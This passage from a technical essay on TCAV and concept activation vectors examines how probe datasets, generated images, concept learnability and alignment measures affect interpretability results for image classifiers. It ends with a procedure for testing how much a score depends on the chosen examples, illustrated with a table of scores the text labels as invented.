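A difference in content does change the terms that determine the CAV's direction, $p(a \mid C)$ and $p(a \mid \text{not } C)$. If ADE20k's sofas mostly stand in fully visible living rooms, its CAV for "sofa" points partly towards living rooms. If Pascal's sofas mostly have people or cats on them, its CAV points partly towards people and cats. Each CAV could detect sofas in its own dataset and still be nearly perpendicular to the other. The problem is probably worse in a network trained to recognise scenes, because its last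 layers likely represent the whole room more strongly than any one piece of furniture.

*Probing the Probes* offers some independent support. It sorted test images by their similarity to a classifier's CAV for "car", and the top images showed road and buildings as well as cars. A CAV built using segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to the car, seemed to represent shiny car parts instead. An object's surroundings can evidently become part of its CAV.

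Still, nobody has separated the effects of base rate and content for ADE20k and Pascal. One could remove images until each concept had the same base rate in both datasets, then retrain the CAVs. If content is the main cause, the similarities would stay low.

### Other models and other datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each method in only one setting because few datasets have suitable concept labels. Their TCAV result comes from one ResNet18, one layer and one pair of datasets. A brief search found no study that repeats the comparison on a transformer or a vision-language model, and none that compares TCAV scores between two labelled datasets.

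The closest experiments make smaller changes than switching datasets. Nicolson and colleagues include a transformer in their work on position, but they vary where the concept appears within one synthetic dataset. Wenkmann and Garreau test CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images, but they vary the number of examples, not their source.

In their CLIP results for the zebra photographs, the variance of the TCAV score with N references followed 0.103/N + 0.000727 at one layer and 0.163/N + 0.00133 at another. With 300 references, the standard deviations are about 0.03 and 0.04. If the score for "striped" fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when an analyst switched to another labelled dataset, new references from the old pool could hardly explain the drop. A new sample of striped pictures from the old dataset still might explain it, so the analyst would have to test that before attributing the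 drop to the switch.

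## Must the examples resemble the training data?

Kim and colleagues say the "key benefit" of defining concepts by examples is that analysts aren't limited to the model's own training data. Anyone can collect thirty photographs and use them to ask a question the model's developers never considered. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who got conflicting scene explanations from ADE20k and Pascal, advise choosing a probe dataset with a distribution similar to the training data's. They admit this is hard, because few large datasets have concept labels and researchers are forced to use Broden or CUB.

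New photographs can satisfy both positions because they can still look like the training photographs. The positions conflict over examples that differ in kind from the training data, such as fabric swatches for a model trained on animals, scans from another hospital or computer-generated pictures.

Concept examples from a different source than the training data can distort a CAV in two ways. First, the new source may shift the activations of all its pictures by the same vector g, perhaps because the camera is sharper. Unless the references also come from that source, g changes the CAV's direction just as a shared grassy background does. Second, the concept itself may affect the activations differently in the new pictures than in pictures like the training data, and no choice of references corrects this. The TCAV score is then based on a change in activations that may never occur in real zebra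 photographs.

### Retraining the last layer

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a probe dataset is from the training data. They reset the last layer of the scene classifier and retrain only that layer on the probe images, using the original model's predictions as targets, whether or not they are correct. They then count how often the retrained model's predictions match the original model's.

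| Model | Probe images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scene classifier | Pascal | 63.7% |
| Scene classifier | ADE20k | 75.7% |
| Bird classifier | CUB test set | 89.3% |

The bird classifier was trained on CUB, so its probe images should closely match its training data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues treat each figure as a strict upper bound on how much of the model a concept-based explanation from that dataset can capture. If a layer that uses all 512 activations fails to match the model on 36% of Pascal images, a short list of concept labels should do no better.

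However, a layer with perfect agreement always exists, because the original last layer is a linear classifier on the same activations. The shortfall means that the probe images don't contain enough information to recover that layer. They may vary too little in ways that matter to the model, or there may be too few of them. The new layer has 365 × 513 = 187,245 parameters. With the 60% training split that Ramaswamy and colleagues use elsewhere, Pascal has about 17 training images per scene class and ADE20k about 32, so some of ADE20k's lead may come from its size. Cutting ADE20k down to Pascal's size would show how much. The bound isn't guaranteed, because a regression on a few concept labels has far fewer parameters and could generalise better from so few images.

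The test is weak evidence about any single CAV. A CAV isn't trained to copy the model's predictions, so 63.7% agreement doesn't mean that a third of the CAVs from Pascal are wrong. A collection of striped fabrics would score very low because it contains no scenes, but it could still define "striped" well. A dataset with 100% agreement could still give a "sofa" vector that points towards living rooms. Low agreement is best read as a warning that the probe images may hardly vary along some direction the model uses, in which case neither the new layer nor a CAV can learn that direction from them.

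Labelling the training images would remove the mismatch between the examples and the training data, but Ramaswamy and colleagues caution that this may lead to overfitting. Held-out images from the same source, like the CUB test set, are safer.

### Skin lesions from different clinics

Medical images suit this question because equipment differs between hospitals while the diagnoses stay the same. Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, examined networks that separate melanomas from harmless moles. They used three collections of skin images: BCN20000 (4,639 images), HAM10000 (4,699) and MSK (1,847). The collections already differ in technical properties such as the settings of the imaging equipment, so the researchers didn't alter any images to create a shift.

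They trained 16 models on each of three collections, 48 in total, and computed TCAV scores for every model on lesions from all three. The concept images came from a fourth collection with labels for eight signs on a dermatologists' checklist. The number of images per sign ranged from 96 for regular streaks to 392 for irregular dots and globules. They trained 20 CAVs per sign for each model.

To compare so many results, Schwinghammer and colleagues introduce a concept detection score. It averages the TCAV scores $T_{c,w}$ over the 20 runs and over a group C of signs that point to the same diagnosis:

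$$\mathrm{CDS} = \frac{1}{20\,|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{w=1}^{20} T_{c,w}$$

If the signs in the group point to the other diagnosis, 1 − T replaces T, so a value of 1 always means that the model uses the signs as a dermatologist would expect.

The source of the lesions made little difference. The median detection score across the models changed by 0.022 on average between collections, and by at most 0.054. For individual models, the median gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring collections was 0.013 to 0.030, depending on the training data and the group of signs. A few models changed much more, by up to 0.238. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that analysts can use TCAV across such shifts without extra precautions.

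That conclusion doesn't extend to the source of the concept examples. All the concept images come from one collection, so each model's CAVs stay the same and only the lesions change. The study supports using existing CAVs on another clinic's patients, but it doesn't show whether that clinic's own pictures of irregular streaks would give the same CAVs. Testing that would require a second labelled collection.

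The averaging may also hide changes in individual concepts. Three of the eight signs are benign according to the checklist. If the score for one sign falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while another rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the detection score stays the same. The choice of layer may also contribute to the stability. Schwinghammer and colleagues take activations just after the last convolutional layer, and if few non-linear steps follow, the gradients hardly depend on the input lesion.

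More extreme inputs can change TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues report in an appendix that they altered a noise image until the network classified it as a zebra with 100% confidence. The TCAV scores for such images had a different distribution from those for real zebras.

In the skin study, models trained on MSK had the lowest detection scores. Schwinghammer and colleagues suggest that the signs are harder to learn from MSK. But the concept collection may also resemble MSK less than it resembles the other two training sets, which would make the CAVs poorer even if the models had learned the signs equally well.

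*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) reports concept directions that are stable across chest X-ray datasets. These directions come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, so the result may not hold for a network that makes diagnoses.

### Pictures from an image generator

Image generators can produce a concept set in minutes from a single prompt. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared such sets with photographs for 41 concepts. They made 200 pictures per concept with each of three generators (Flux 1.1, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5) and computed CAVs at two late layers of four networks trained on ImageNet.

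When each channel was averaged over all positions, CAVs from generated pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59 with CAVs from photographs, depending on the generator. Similarity varied widely between concepts. For "cloister", it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion but only 0.39 with GPT-Image-1, while for "cast iron" it did not exceed 0.31 with any generator.

Astolfi and colleagues also report standard TCAV scores, which show whether an analyst's conclusion would have changed. The table gives two of the more striking cases, "leopard print" for the leopard class and "spotted" for the dalmatian class, with scores averaged over networks and layers.

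| Concept | Source of pictures | Similarity to the photographs' CAV | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard print | Photographs | – | 0.98 |
| | Flux | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| | GPT-Image-1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| | Stable Diffusion | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Spotted | Photographs | – | 0.94 |
| | Flux | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| | GPT-Image-1 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| | Stable Diffusion | 0.40 | 0.39 |

For leopard print, the score follows the CAV similarity. For "spotted", however, the generator with the least similar CAV gives almost the same score as the photographs, while the other two average below 0.5. Scores also vary between networks and layers, with a spread of about 0.4 around each of these low averages.

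Many conclusions stay the same when the source of the concept examples changes. "Steeple" scores at least 0.98 for churches with all four sources, and "honeycombed" scores at least 0.97 for honeycombs. Other conclusions depend on the source. For overskirts, "woven" scores 0.05 with photographs but 0.63 with Flux images.

Scores can still differ widely when the concept examples are all photographs. Astolfi and colleagues took photographs for "dotted" from the Describable Textures Dataset and for "spotted" from search engines. For dalmatians, "dotted" scores 0.17 and "spotted" scores 0.94. The two words differ slightly in meaning, but many analysts would accept either for a dalmatian's coat, and the choice between them changes the score more than any generator does in the examples above.

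The scores also depend on how one measures importance. For "spotted" with Flux, the TCAV score barely changes, but De Santis and colleagues' attribution falls from 0.171 to 0.032. The sensitivity can keep its sign while losing most of its magnitude.

One problem is that generated pictures of a concept look too much alike. Astolfi and colleagues split concept sets into two random subsets and compared the CAVs from each. The two CAVs agreed more closely for generated images than for photographs at every size. An analyst who relied on this agreement would think the generated set was better, even though the CAVs may agree only because the generator keeps producing similar leopard prints.

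Generated pictures may also carry a signature, the vector g from above. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) paired photographs with generated versions meant to show the same objects, and compared activations in a layer of 64 neurons. Among neurons that were strongly active for the photograph, activation was higher for the photograph in 92–96% of comparisons. This figure is inflated because they picked the neurons for their high values on the photographs, and a second photograph would probably have scored lower too. In a fairer comparison, using neurons whose label matches an object in the scene, activation was higher for the photograph in 66% of comparisons when the generator worked from a text prompt, and in 74% when it also had the photograph to copy from.

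Astolfi and colleagues contrast both kinds of concept picture with the same references, so such a signature would lower the similarity. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because if g were perpendicular to the concept vector, it would have to be about 1.6 times as long as that vector to lower the similarity to 0.54 by itself. An analyst can remove a constant signature by generating the references with the same tool, but this won't make the concept pictures more varied.

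As a further check, Astolfi and colleagues edited the class images to remove the concept, for example by taking the grass out of pictures of golf balls. The attribution fell by an average of 0.031 with CAVs from photographs and 0.013 to 0.016 with generated CAVs. This favours photographs, but the generated CAVs often gave lower attributions before the edit, so their attributions had less room to fall.

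Fine-tuning the image generator on a few real photographs seems to help. *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* (Campi, De Santis and colleagues, 2025) found generated CAVs faithful mainly for simpler concepts such as textures, and reported promising results from this fine-tuning. In its supplement, the similarity for "pen" rises from 0.32 with plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.93 with what appears to be the tuned version, but for "cast iron" it rises only from 0.52 to 0.54. If the photographs used for tuning were also in the comparison set, that overlap would explain part of the rise.

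*Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (2024) tunes the generator on the TCAV score itself, using the score in place of a person's preferences, to discover concepts that matter to a network. This is a reasonable way to search for ideas, but the resulting score can't then serve as evidence that the concept matters. If meaningless concept sets have scores that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of 20 scores will be about 0.87 by chance.

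### Snow and huskies

Examples that match the training data inherit its correlations, which is the strongest objection to using such examples. If 40% of the snow pictures in a model's training data show huskies, and almost none of the reference images do, the dogs will affect the snow CAV, just as the grass affected the stripes CAV. Snow could then get a TCAV score of 1 for huskies even though the model doesn't use snow as evidence for them, a problem that can be avoided by using snow pictures without dogs.

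A high score from dog-free snow is therefore better evidence that the model relies on snow, but a low score is harder to interpret. If few training images showed snow without an animal, an empty ski slope may not produce the same activations as snow around a husky, so the model might depend heavily on snow behind dogs and still get a low score. This is the best argument for Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice. It applies equally to using red circles to test Nicolson and colleagues' second model, because every red shape in that model's training data was a triangle.

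Class balance often lets an analyst use pictures like those in the training data and still cancel the correlation between huskies and snow, by contrasting huskies in snow with huskies on grass. But it can be hard to find enough pictures. If 95% of 1,000 husky photographs show snow, only 50 are left for the references. An image generator could supply more, provided it makes both groups, so that its artifacts cancel as well.

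### Whose data is the question about?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset. If they are right, the examples should resemble the data the analyst wants to know about, which may differ from the training data.

In Kim and colleagues' study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the model graded photographs of the retina from 0 to 4. It often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and aneurysms had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1 even though they are a sign of a higher grade. To explain a mistake like this on the developers' own test images, an analyst should take both the aneurysm pictures and the reference images from held-out photographs of the same kind.

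A clinic that wants to use the model with a different camera should take the concept pictures, references and graded images from that camera to test whether aneurysms play the same role in its own patients' results. If it combined its own aneurysm pictures with the developers' references, the CAV would also reflect the difference between the cameras.

Labelling aneurysms takes an expert's time, so the clinic may not be able to do this right away. The skin-lesion results suggest an easier first step, which is to apply the developers' CAVs to the clinic's patients. If the scores differ from the developers', the role of aneurysms may have changed with the camera, and labelling the clinic's own examples becomes worth the expert's time. If the scores match, the clinic still doesn't know whether its own pictures of aneurysms would give the same CAV.

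## Must a concept be easy to learn to explain a class?

Well-chosen examples are of little use if the model can barely detect the concept they show. If a network recognises bedrooms by their beds, it must first detect a bed and then use it as evidence for a bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this probably isn't what happens if "bed" is harder to learn than "bedroom". A network that misses many beds but few bedrooms must often recognise bedrooms by other means. They conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are learnable, meaning that a simple classifier on a model's features can predict them on unseen images. They call this condition necessary but not sufficient. A network could detect sky almost perfectly without using it to recognise bedrooms.

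### Average precision at a common base rate

To test the argument, we have to compare how hard "toilet" and "bathroom" are to learn, even if one is much more common than the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues do this with a normalised form of average precision.

To compute ordinary average precision, the analyst ranks the test images by the classifier's score, from highest to lowest. At each image that shows a toilet, the analyst calculates the precision, which is the share of images up to and including that one that show a toilet. The average precision is the mean of these values. If the three toilet images in a small test set rank first, third and sixth, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision is 0.72.

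*Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out that a random ranking has an average precision equal to the base rate, so common concepts look easier than rare ones. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) found this problem in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, using a photo collection containing 4,528 people and 244 cows. One detector had an average precision of 0.41 for people and 0.21 for cows. When they replaced the number of objects in the formula with the same constant for every category, it scored 0.21 for people and 0.31 for cows, so people were harder to detect.

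Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, adapted the idea to classifiers that judge a whole image. With a chosen base rate π, the normalised precision is

$$P_\pi = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where R is the share of positives that the classifier finds and F is the share of negatives on which it raises a false alarm. This correction moved "person" from 2nd to 13th place among the 20 classes in their 2012 competition.

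Suppose a classifier finds 90% of toilets and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images. At a base rate of 1/365, a set of 36,500 images has 100 with a toilet and 36,400 without. The classifier finds 90 toilets and raises 364 false alarms, so its precision is 90/454, or about 20%. At a base rate of one half, the same classifier has a precision of 99%.

The AUC is the same at both base rates because it depends only on R and F. A concept can therefore have a high AUC and a low average precision. A 1% false alarm rate hardly affects the AUC, but when positives are rare, 1% of the negatives can outnumber them. *Metrics reloaded* gives a simulated example with an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) warns that ROC curves, from which the AUC is calculated, can mislead readers when negatives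 far outnumber positives. But *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) cautions against assuming that precision-based measures are always better for rare classes.

### Concepts against classes

Ramaswamy and colleagues used a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet to compute features for the probe images, then fitted a logistic regression on those features for each concept. For the classes, they used the predictions of the models they wanted to explain. They set the base rate to 1/365 when comparing Broden concepts with the scene classes of Places365, and to 1/200 when comparing 112 bird attributes with the 200 species in CUB.

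The last column of the table below gives a rough AUC equivalent for each median, assuming the scores of positive and negative images follow normal distributions with equal spread.

| | Median normalised average precision | Random ranking | Corresponding AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 7.6% | 0.3% | 90% |
| Places365 classes | 37.5% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Bird concepts | 2.3% | 0.5% | 77% |
| Bird classes | 65.9% | 0.5% | 99% |

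The concepts are harder to learn than the classes by both measures. For Broden, though, the gap is much smaller in AUC (90% for concepts against 97% for classes) than in the other measure (7.6% against 37.5%), and the 90% is consistent with the high AUCs of the CAVs from ADE20k and Pascal. The bird concepts are far behind the bird classes on both measures.

The medians don't show whether each class has a few easy concepts of its own. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder. They compared the normalised average precision of each of ten randomly chosen scenes with that of the scene's five most important concepts.

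| Scene | Its five most important concepts |
|---|---|
| Bathroom (43.3) | toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1), screen door (9.6) |
| Kitchen (33.9) | work surface (24.8), stove (18.2), cabinet (10.3), refrigerator (8.8), doorframe (2.8) |
| Indoor store (20.4) | shanties (72.5), patty (18.5), bookcase (13.5), shelf (4.2), cup (1.3) |
| Water park (38.3) | roller coaster (73.0), hot tub (59.1), playground (44.9), ride (38.0), swimming pool (36.7) |

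Of the 50 concepts across the ten scenes, 36 were harder to learn than their scene. Every scene had at least one harder concept, and for bathrooms and kitchens all five were harder. A few of the 36 were practically tied with their scene, such as "ride" for the water park.

Ramaswamy and colleagues open their paper by explaining the class "bedroom" with 37 concepts, and they appear to mark 33 of these as harder to learn than the class. "Bed", which has by far the largest weight, is not one of the 33, so it doesn't seem to have this problem.

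One recommendation is to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. But an easy concept can evidently be a worse explanation than a hard one. Applied strictly, the rule would leave only "shanties" to explain the indoor store, and no concepts at all for bathrooms or kitchens.

### Does the comparison treat concepts fairly?

Normalisation removes the effect of base rates on the measurement, but the classifier still has fewer examples of a rare concept to learn from. Ramaswamy and colleagues included every concept with more than 10 positive images. If they split the data 60/20/20, as they did when comparing datasets, a concept with 11 positives would have about seven for training and two for testing. Places365 has thousands of training photographs per class.

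A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of examples could explain much of the Broden gap. It assumes a concept as easy to learn as the median scene class, with a normalised average precision of 37.5% given unlimited examples. It also assumes that the 512 features are independent with equal variance, and that the analyst uses a difference of means with plenty of references. With 54 positive training images, the expected precision drops to about 7.6%, the median that Ramaswamy and colleagues report for concepts. With seven, it is below 1%. The drop is probably smaller for real features.

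A shortage of positive images can't explain why concepts are harder to learn than classes for birds. Each of the 112 attributes is typical of at least 10 species, so a concept generally has more positive images than a single species. Yet the gap in learnability is even wider for birds than for scenes.

The bird comparison has a different weakness because its concepts and classes don't share the same features. The species network was trained on birds, whereas the concept classifiers use features from a general ImageNet model, which may not represent bill shape well. Ramaswamy and colleagues addressed this objection for scenes by trying features from a Places365 model, which made no significant difference, but they report no such check for birds. So the scene comparison controls for the features but not the number of examples, and the bird comparison does the reverse.

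A fairer test would use, say, 50 images of bathrooms and 50 of toilets, and train the same kind of classifier for each concept on the scene model's features. If "toilet" were still harder to learn, neither the features nor the number of examples could explain the difference.

Missing labels also lower concepts' scores, which Ramaswamy and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose cups appear in 2% of images but the annotators labelled only half of them. A perfect cup detector would then find cups in about 1% of the images without a cup label, and these would count as false alarms. Its ordinary precision would be 50%, but its normalised average precision at a base rate of 1/365 would be only 21%, because the normalisation gives each false alarm more weight than it has in the data.

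People don't always agree with the labels either. In a separate study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, online participants found about 72% of the labelled concepts in an image when they had 8 to check, and 57% when they had 32. Carelessness may explain part of what they missed, but some labelled objects are probably hard to see.

Another objection is that a concept may be hard to recognise in general but easy to recognise in images of the class being explained. A toilet photographed from the bathroom door is much easier to recognise than one half hidden in the corner of a hotel room. If the network reliably detects toilets in typical bathroom pictures, it could use them to recognise bathrooms even though it misses many toilets elsewhere.

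### Many weak cues

The argument also assumes that a class can't be easier to recognise than the evidence for it. That is roughly right when there is only one piece of evidence, but wrong when there are many.

Cues that each separate a class poorly can separate it well together. Suppose ten independent cues each separate one bird species from the others only as well as the median concept classifier separates its attribute, with a normalised average precision of 2.3%. In the normal model used for the table above, the distance between positives and negatives grows with the square root of the number of cues, so the ten cues together have an AUC of about 99% and a normalised average precision of about 69%, slightly above the median for bird classes. Real cues overlap, so it would take more than ten to reach this level.

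The bird network may be a counterexample. It is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the labelled attributes and then predicts the species from those predictions. It therefore recognises species through its concept outputs, although Ramaswamy and colleagues find the concepts much harder to learn than the species. The example is weakened by the fact that they measured how hard the concepts are to learn using another network's features, and that the concept outputs of such models can carry information about the class beyond the concept.

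A concept can thus play a part in a prediction without being easy to learn. But a network that relies on dozens of weak cues doesn't recognise bathrooms "by the toilet" as most readers would understand that phrase. If "screen door" scores 9.6 and "bathroom" 43.3, screen doors can hardly be the main way the network recognises bathrooms, though they may contribute.

Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't compute TCAV scores in this part of their work, so we don't know whether concepts that are hard to learn get misleading scores. A CAV for a hard concept is likely to be noisier, so the analyst should at least report how well its classifier performs on unseen images.

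### Does an accurate classifier capture the concept?

Good performance on unseen images doesn't show that a CAV represents the intended concept. Everingham and colleagues found that "boat" was among the easier classes to recognise in an image but among the hardest to locate. They suggest that a classifier can take water as a sign of a boat, which doesn't help to locate it. Similarly, a classifier for "toilet" may respond to tiles and washbasins. "Toilet" would then get a high learnability score because the network recognises bathrooms, whereas the explanation assumes that the network uses toilets to recognise bathrooms.

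*Probing the Probes* examines this gap between accuracy and what it calls concept alignment, the degree to which a CAV captures the intended concept. The experiments use 148 object concepts from Broden and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each concept appears in at least 150 images and covers at least 1% of the image area. The researchers trained each CAV on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each.

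For the first experiment, they built CAVs without any labelled examples of the concept. They trained an ordinary classifier for, say, "car", then ran it on images without cars and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as cars. They then trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from other images without cars. At recognising the original concepts, the second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

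*Probing the Probes* takes this as evidence that ordinary CAVs rely heavily on spurious correlations, features that help to predict the concept but aren't necessary for it. The false positives for "car" support this reading, since they showed roads and buildings. But those for "dog" seemed to share features of living animals, and a direction learned from other furry animals is close to one for "dog", though not the same.

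The selection also guarantees some of the similarity. Let $v$ be the first CAV, and suppose the activations of images without the concept follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma_-$. The false positives are the images that lie beyond a threshold along $v$. Their mean differs from the mean of all images without the concept by

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid v \cdot a > t] - \mathbb{E}[a] \;\propto\; \Sigma_- v$$

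If the activations vary equally in all directions, this difference points exactly along $v$. The second classifier would then tend to recover the first CAV whether it represented cars, roads or nothing at all. The similarity of 0.62 therefore can't tell us how much of the original CAV is spurious. The accuracy of 74% is more informative, because it shows that a classifier can do fairly well on a concept without having seen a labelled example of it. (Some false positives may still contain a car that the annotators missed.)

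The researchers also tried removing the shared part from the original CAV:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v)\, v_{\text{fp}}$$

After the subtraction, roads and vegetation were much less prominent in synthetic images that maximise similarity to the "car" CAV. This is promising, but the subtraction may also remove part of the concept, since the two CAVs would share some of it.

### Three measures of alignment

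*Probing the Probes* proposes three kinds of measure to supplement accuracy. The first, "hard accuracy", is the accuracy on test images in which a random image without the concept replaces the original background. A CAV that relies on roads to recognise cars should fail on these images.

The segmentation score measures where in the image the evidence comes from. For each position in the layer's grid, it adds up the products of activations and CAV weights over the channels, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant. Write $\phi^+$ for this sum with negative values set to zero, and let $m$ be 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. The score for one image is then

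$$S = \frac{\sum_{h,w} m_{h,w}\,\phi^+_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w} \phi^+_{h,w}}$$

This is the share of the positive evidence that falls on the object.

The third measure, augmentation robustness, shows how little the CAV responds to edits that preserve the concept, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If an edit changes the activations by $\Delta z$ and the CAV $v$ has length one, the robustness is 1 minus the average of $|v \cdot \Delta z| / \|\Delta z\|$.

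The table compares four ways of computing CAVs. Two are the ordinary classifier and the difference of means. "Segmentation" trains the CAV to predict which positions contain the object, and "mixed" is an equal blend of the classifier and segmentation CAVs. A fifth method, which trained on both objectives at once, was hard to optimise. "Averaged" means that each channel has the same weight at all positions. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between CAVs for different concepts, and a high value probably indicates misalignment.

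| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Similarity between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.086 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.336 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| Classifier, averaged | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.073 |
| Difference of means, averaged | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.362 |
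| Segmentation, averaged | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.055 |
| Mixed, averaged | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.055 |

The ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 82.9% to 55.1% when the backgrounds change, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The segmentation CAVs lose the least accuracy. They have the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest hard accuracy, so an analyst who chose a method by ordinary accuracy would not pick them.

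Some of the drop may come from the editing. A car pasted into a photograph of a kitchen has unnatural edges and lighting, and the network may not represent it as a car. Pasting cars onto other roads would be a useful control. If accuracy fell just as far, the editing would explain the drop rather than the loss of the usual background.

The segmentation score also needs a baseline. If the positive evidence were spread evenly over the image, the score would equal the share of the image that the object covers. A score of 0.161 would be no better than chance for objects that fill 16% of the image, but quite good for objects that fill 2%. The differences between methods are easier to interpret, since all methods were tested on the same concepts.

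Robustness is the least convincing of the three, because a high value means little unless the CAV also recognises the concept. With backgrounds replaced, robustness was 0.938 for the classifier and 0.990 for segmentation. In a layer with about 100,000 activations, however, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any change and has an expected robustness of about 0.997. None of the four methods without averaging scored that high on any of the edits.

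When the researchers increased the training set from 10 to 250 images of each kind, classifier and segmentation CAVs kept getting more accurate, while the difference of means started well but hardly improved. The researchers attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 car pictures show a road, the one without a road barely changes the mean, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to it. They recommend the difference of means when there are few examples and a classifier when there are many.

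The two methods produced almost identical CAVs with 10 examples but less similar ones with 50. Their similarity in small samples is therefore a poor guide to CAVs trained on thousands of ADE20k images.

### Different vectors, similar scores

Misaligned CAVs don't necessarily produce different TCAV scores. *Probing the Probes* computed scores for the concept "dog" and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 117 of which are dog breeds. For every class, it measured the sensitivities on pictures of dogs, not on pictures of that class.

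With every method, moving the activations towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds in about 70% of cases. For most other classes, the figure was close to 50%. Scores from different methods rose and fell together across the classes, and most of the remaining difference was a small constant shift that nearly disappeared with the averaged CAVs.

If the CAVs differ mainly in directions that hardly affect the class outputs, the choice of method matters little to an analyst who cares only about TCAV scores. But all the methods learned from the same kind of labelled pictures, so the scores could also agree because every CAV picked up the same background. TCAV scores for the false-positive CAVs would have been a useful comparison. If they were similar, they would show that a CAV can give a "correct" result without examples of dogs.

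The comparison covers only one concept, which is easy to learn for a network trained on so many breeds. All the concepts in the wider study are objects with a definite outline, so its findings may not apply to textures or abstract concepts. Even a small constant shift can matter for a class near the baseline, where it could move the score from 0.48 to 0.53.

The choice of layer affected the scores more than the choice of method. Most layers gave similar results, but in several late layers the scores for dog breeds didn't stand out clearly from the rest. More training images helped only slightly for most methods. Classifiers tend to become more accurate in later layers, so an analyst who picks the layer with the highest accuracy could choose one where the concept "dog" appears not to matter for classifying dogs.

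## How can an analyst test for dependence on the examples?

An analyst uses 60 pictures of striped fabric as examples of the concept "striped", which gets an average TCAV score of 0.72 for zebras. To find out how much that score depends on those 60 pictures, the analyst has to change the pictures and recompute the score, which takes five steps.

1. Split the concept set at random into two halves of 30. Crops or near-copies of one photograph go in the same half.
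2. Gather a second concept set from an independent source, such as animal coats that someone else has collected, and split it too.
3. Train CAVs on the halves and compare the cosine similarities within each source with those between sources. The CAVs in a comparison should share neither concept pictures nor references.
4. Draw several reference sets and compute the TCAV score for every pairing of a concept half with a reference set.
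5. Report the whole range of scores and the number of pairings on each side of 0.5.

Only some of these steps are published advice. Redrawing the references comes from the original TCAV paper. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared CAVs from two datasets and suggest that developers of concept-based methods publish such analyses when they release a method. Their evidence doesn't show how well two halves of one dataset agree, so the splits test this. Using the full set of pairings addresses a weakness of the usual t-test, which relies on a single concept set.

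Nicolson and colleagues recommend three other checks: computing CAVs at several layers, verifying that related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping how a CAV's weight is distributed across the image. They find that CAVs for one concept at two layers can't have the same effect on the rest of the network. A disagreement between fabrics and coats at one layer may therefore be absent at the next, so the five steps are worth repeating at a few layers.

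For step 3, suppose the two fabric halves have a cosine similarity of 0.60, the two coat halves 0.50, and a fabric half and a coat half 0.30. If the sources differed only by random error, we would expect a similarity of about √(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.55 between a fabric half and a coat half. Since 0.30 is well below that, fabrics and coats probably define different directions. If the two halves of each source had a similarity of only 0.10, the analyst could learn almost nothing about the sources from this comparison and would need more pictures first.

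When the second source is a large labelled collection, an analyst can use the retrained-last-layer test to check early whether the collection is too different from the training data.

### Dividing up the variance

With four concept halves and four reference sets, step 4 gives 16 scores. The ones below are invented.

| Concept set | References 1 | References 2 | References 3 | References 4 | Mean |
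|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrics, first half | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Fabrics, second half | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Coats, first half | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Coats, second half | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Eleven scores are above 0.5 and five are below. An analyst who had only the fabrics would have seen eight scores above 0.5 and no sign that the result depends on the examples.

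Statisticians call this a two-way design. It treats each score as a sum of four parts:

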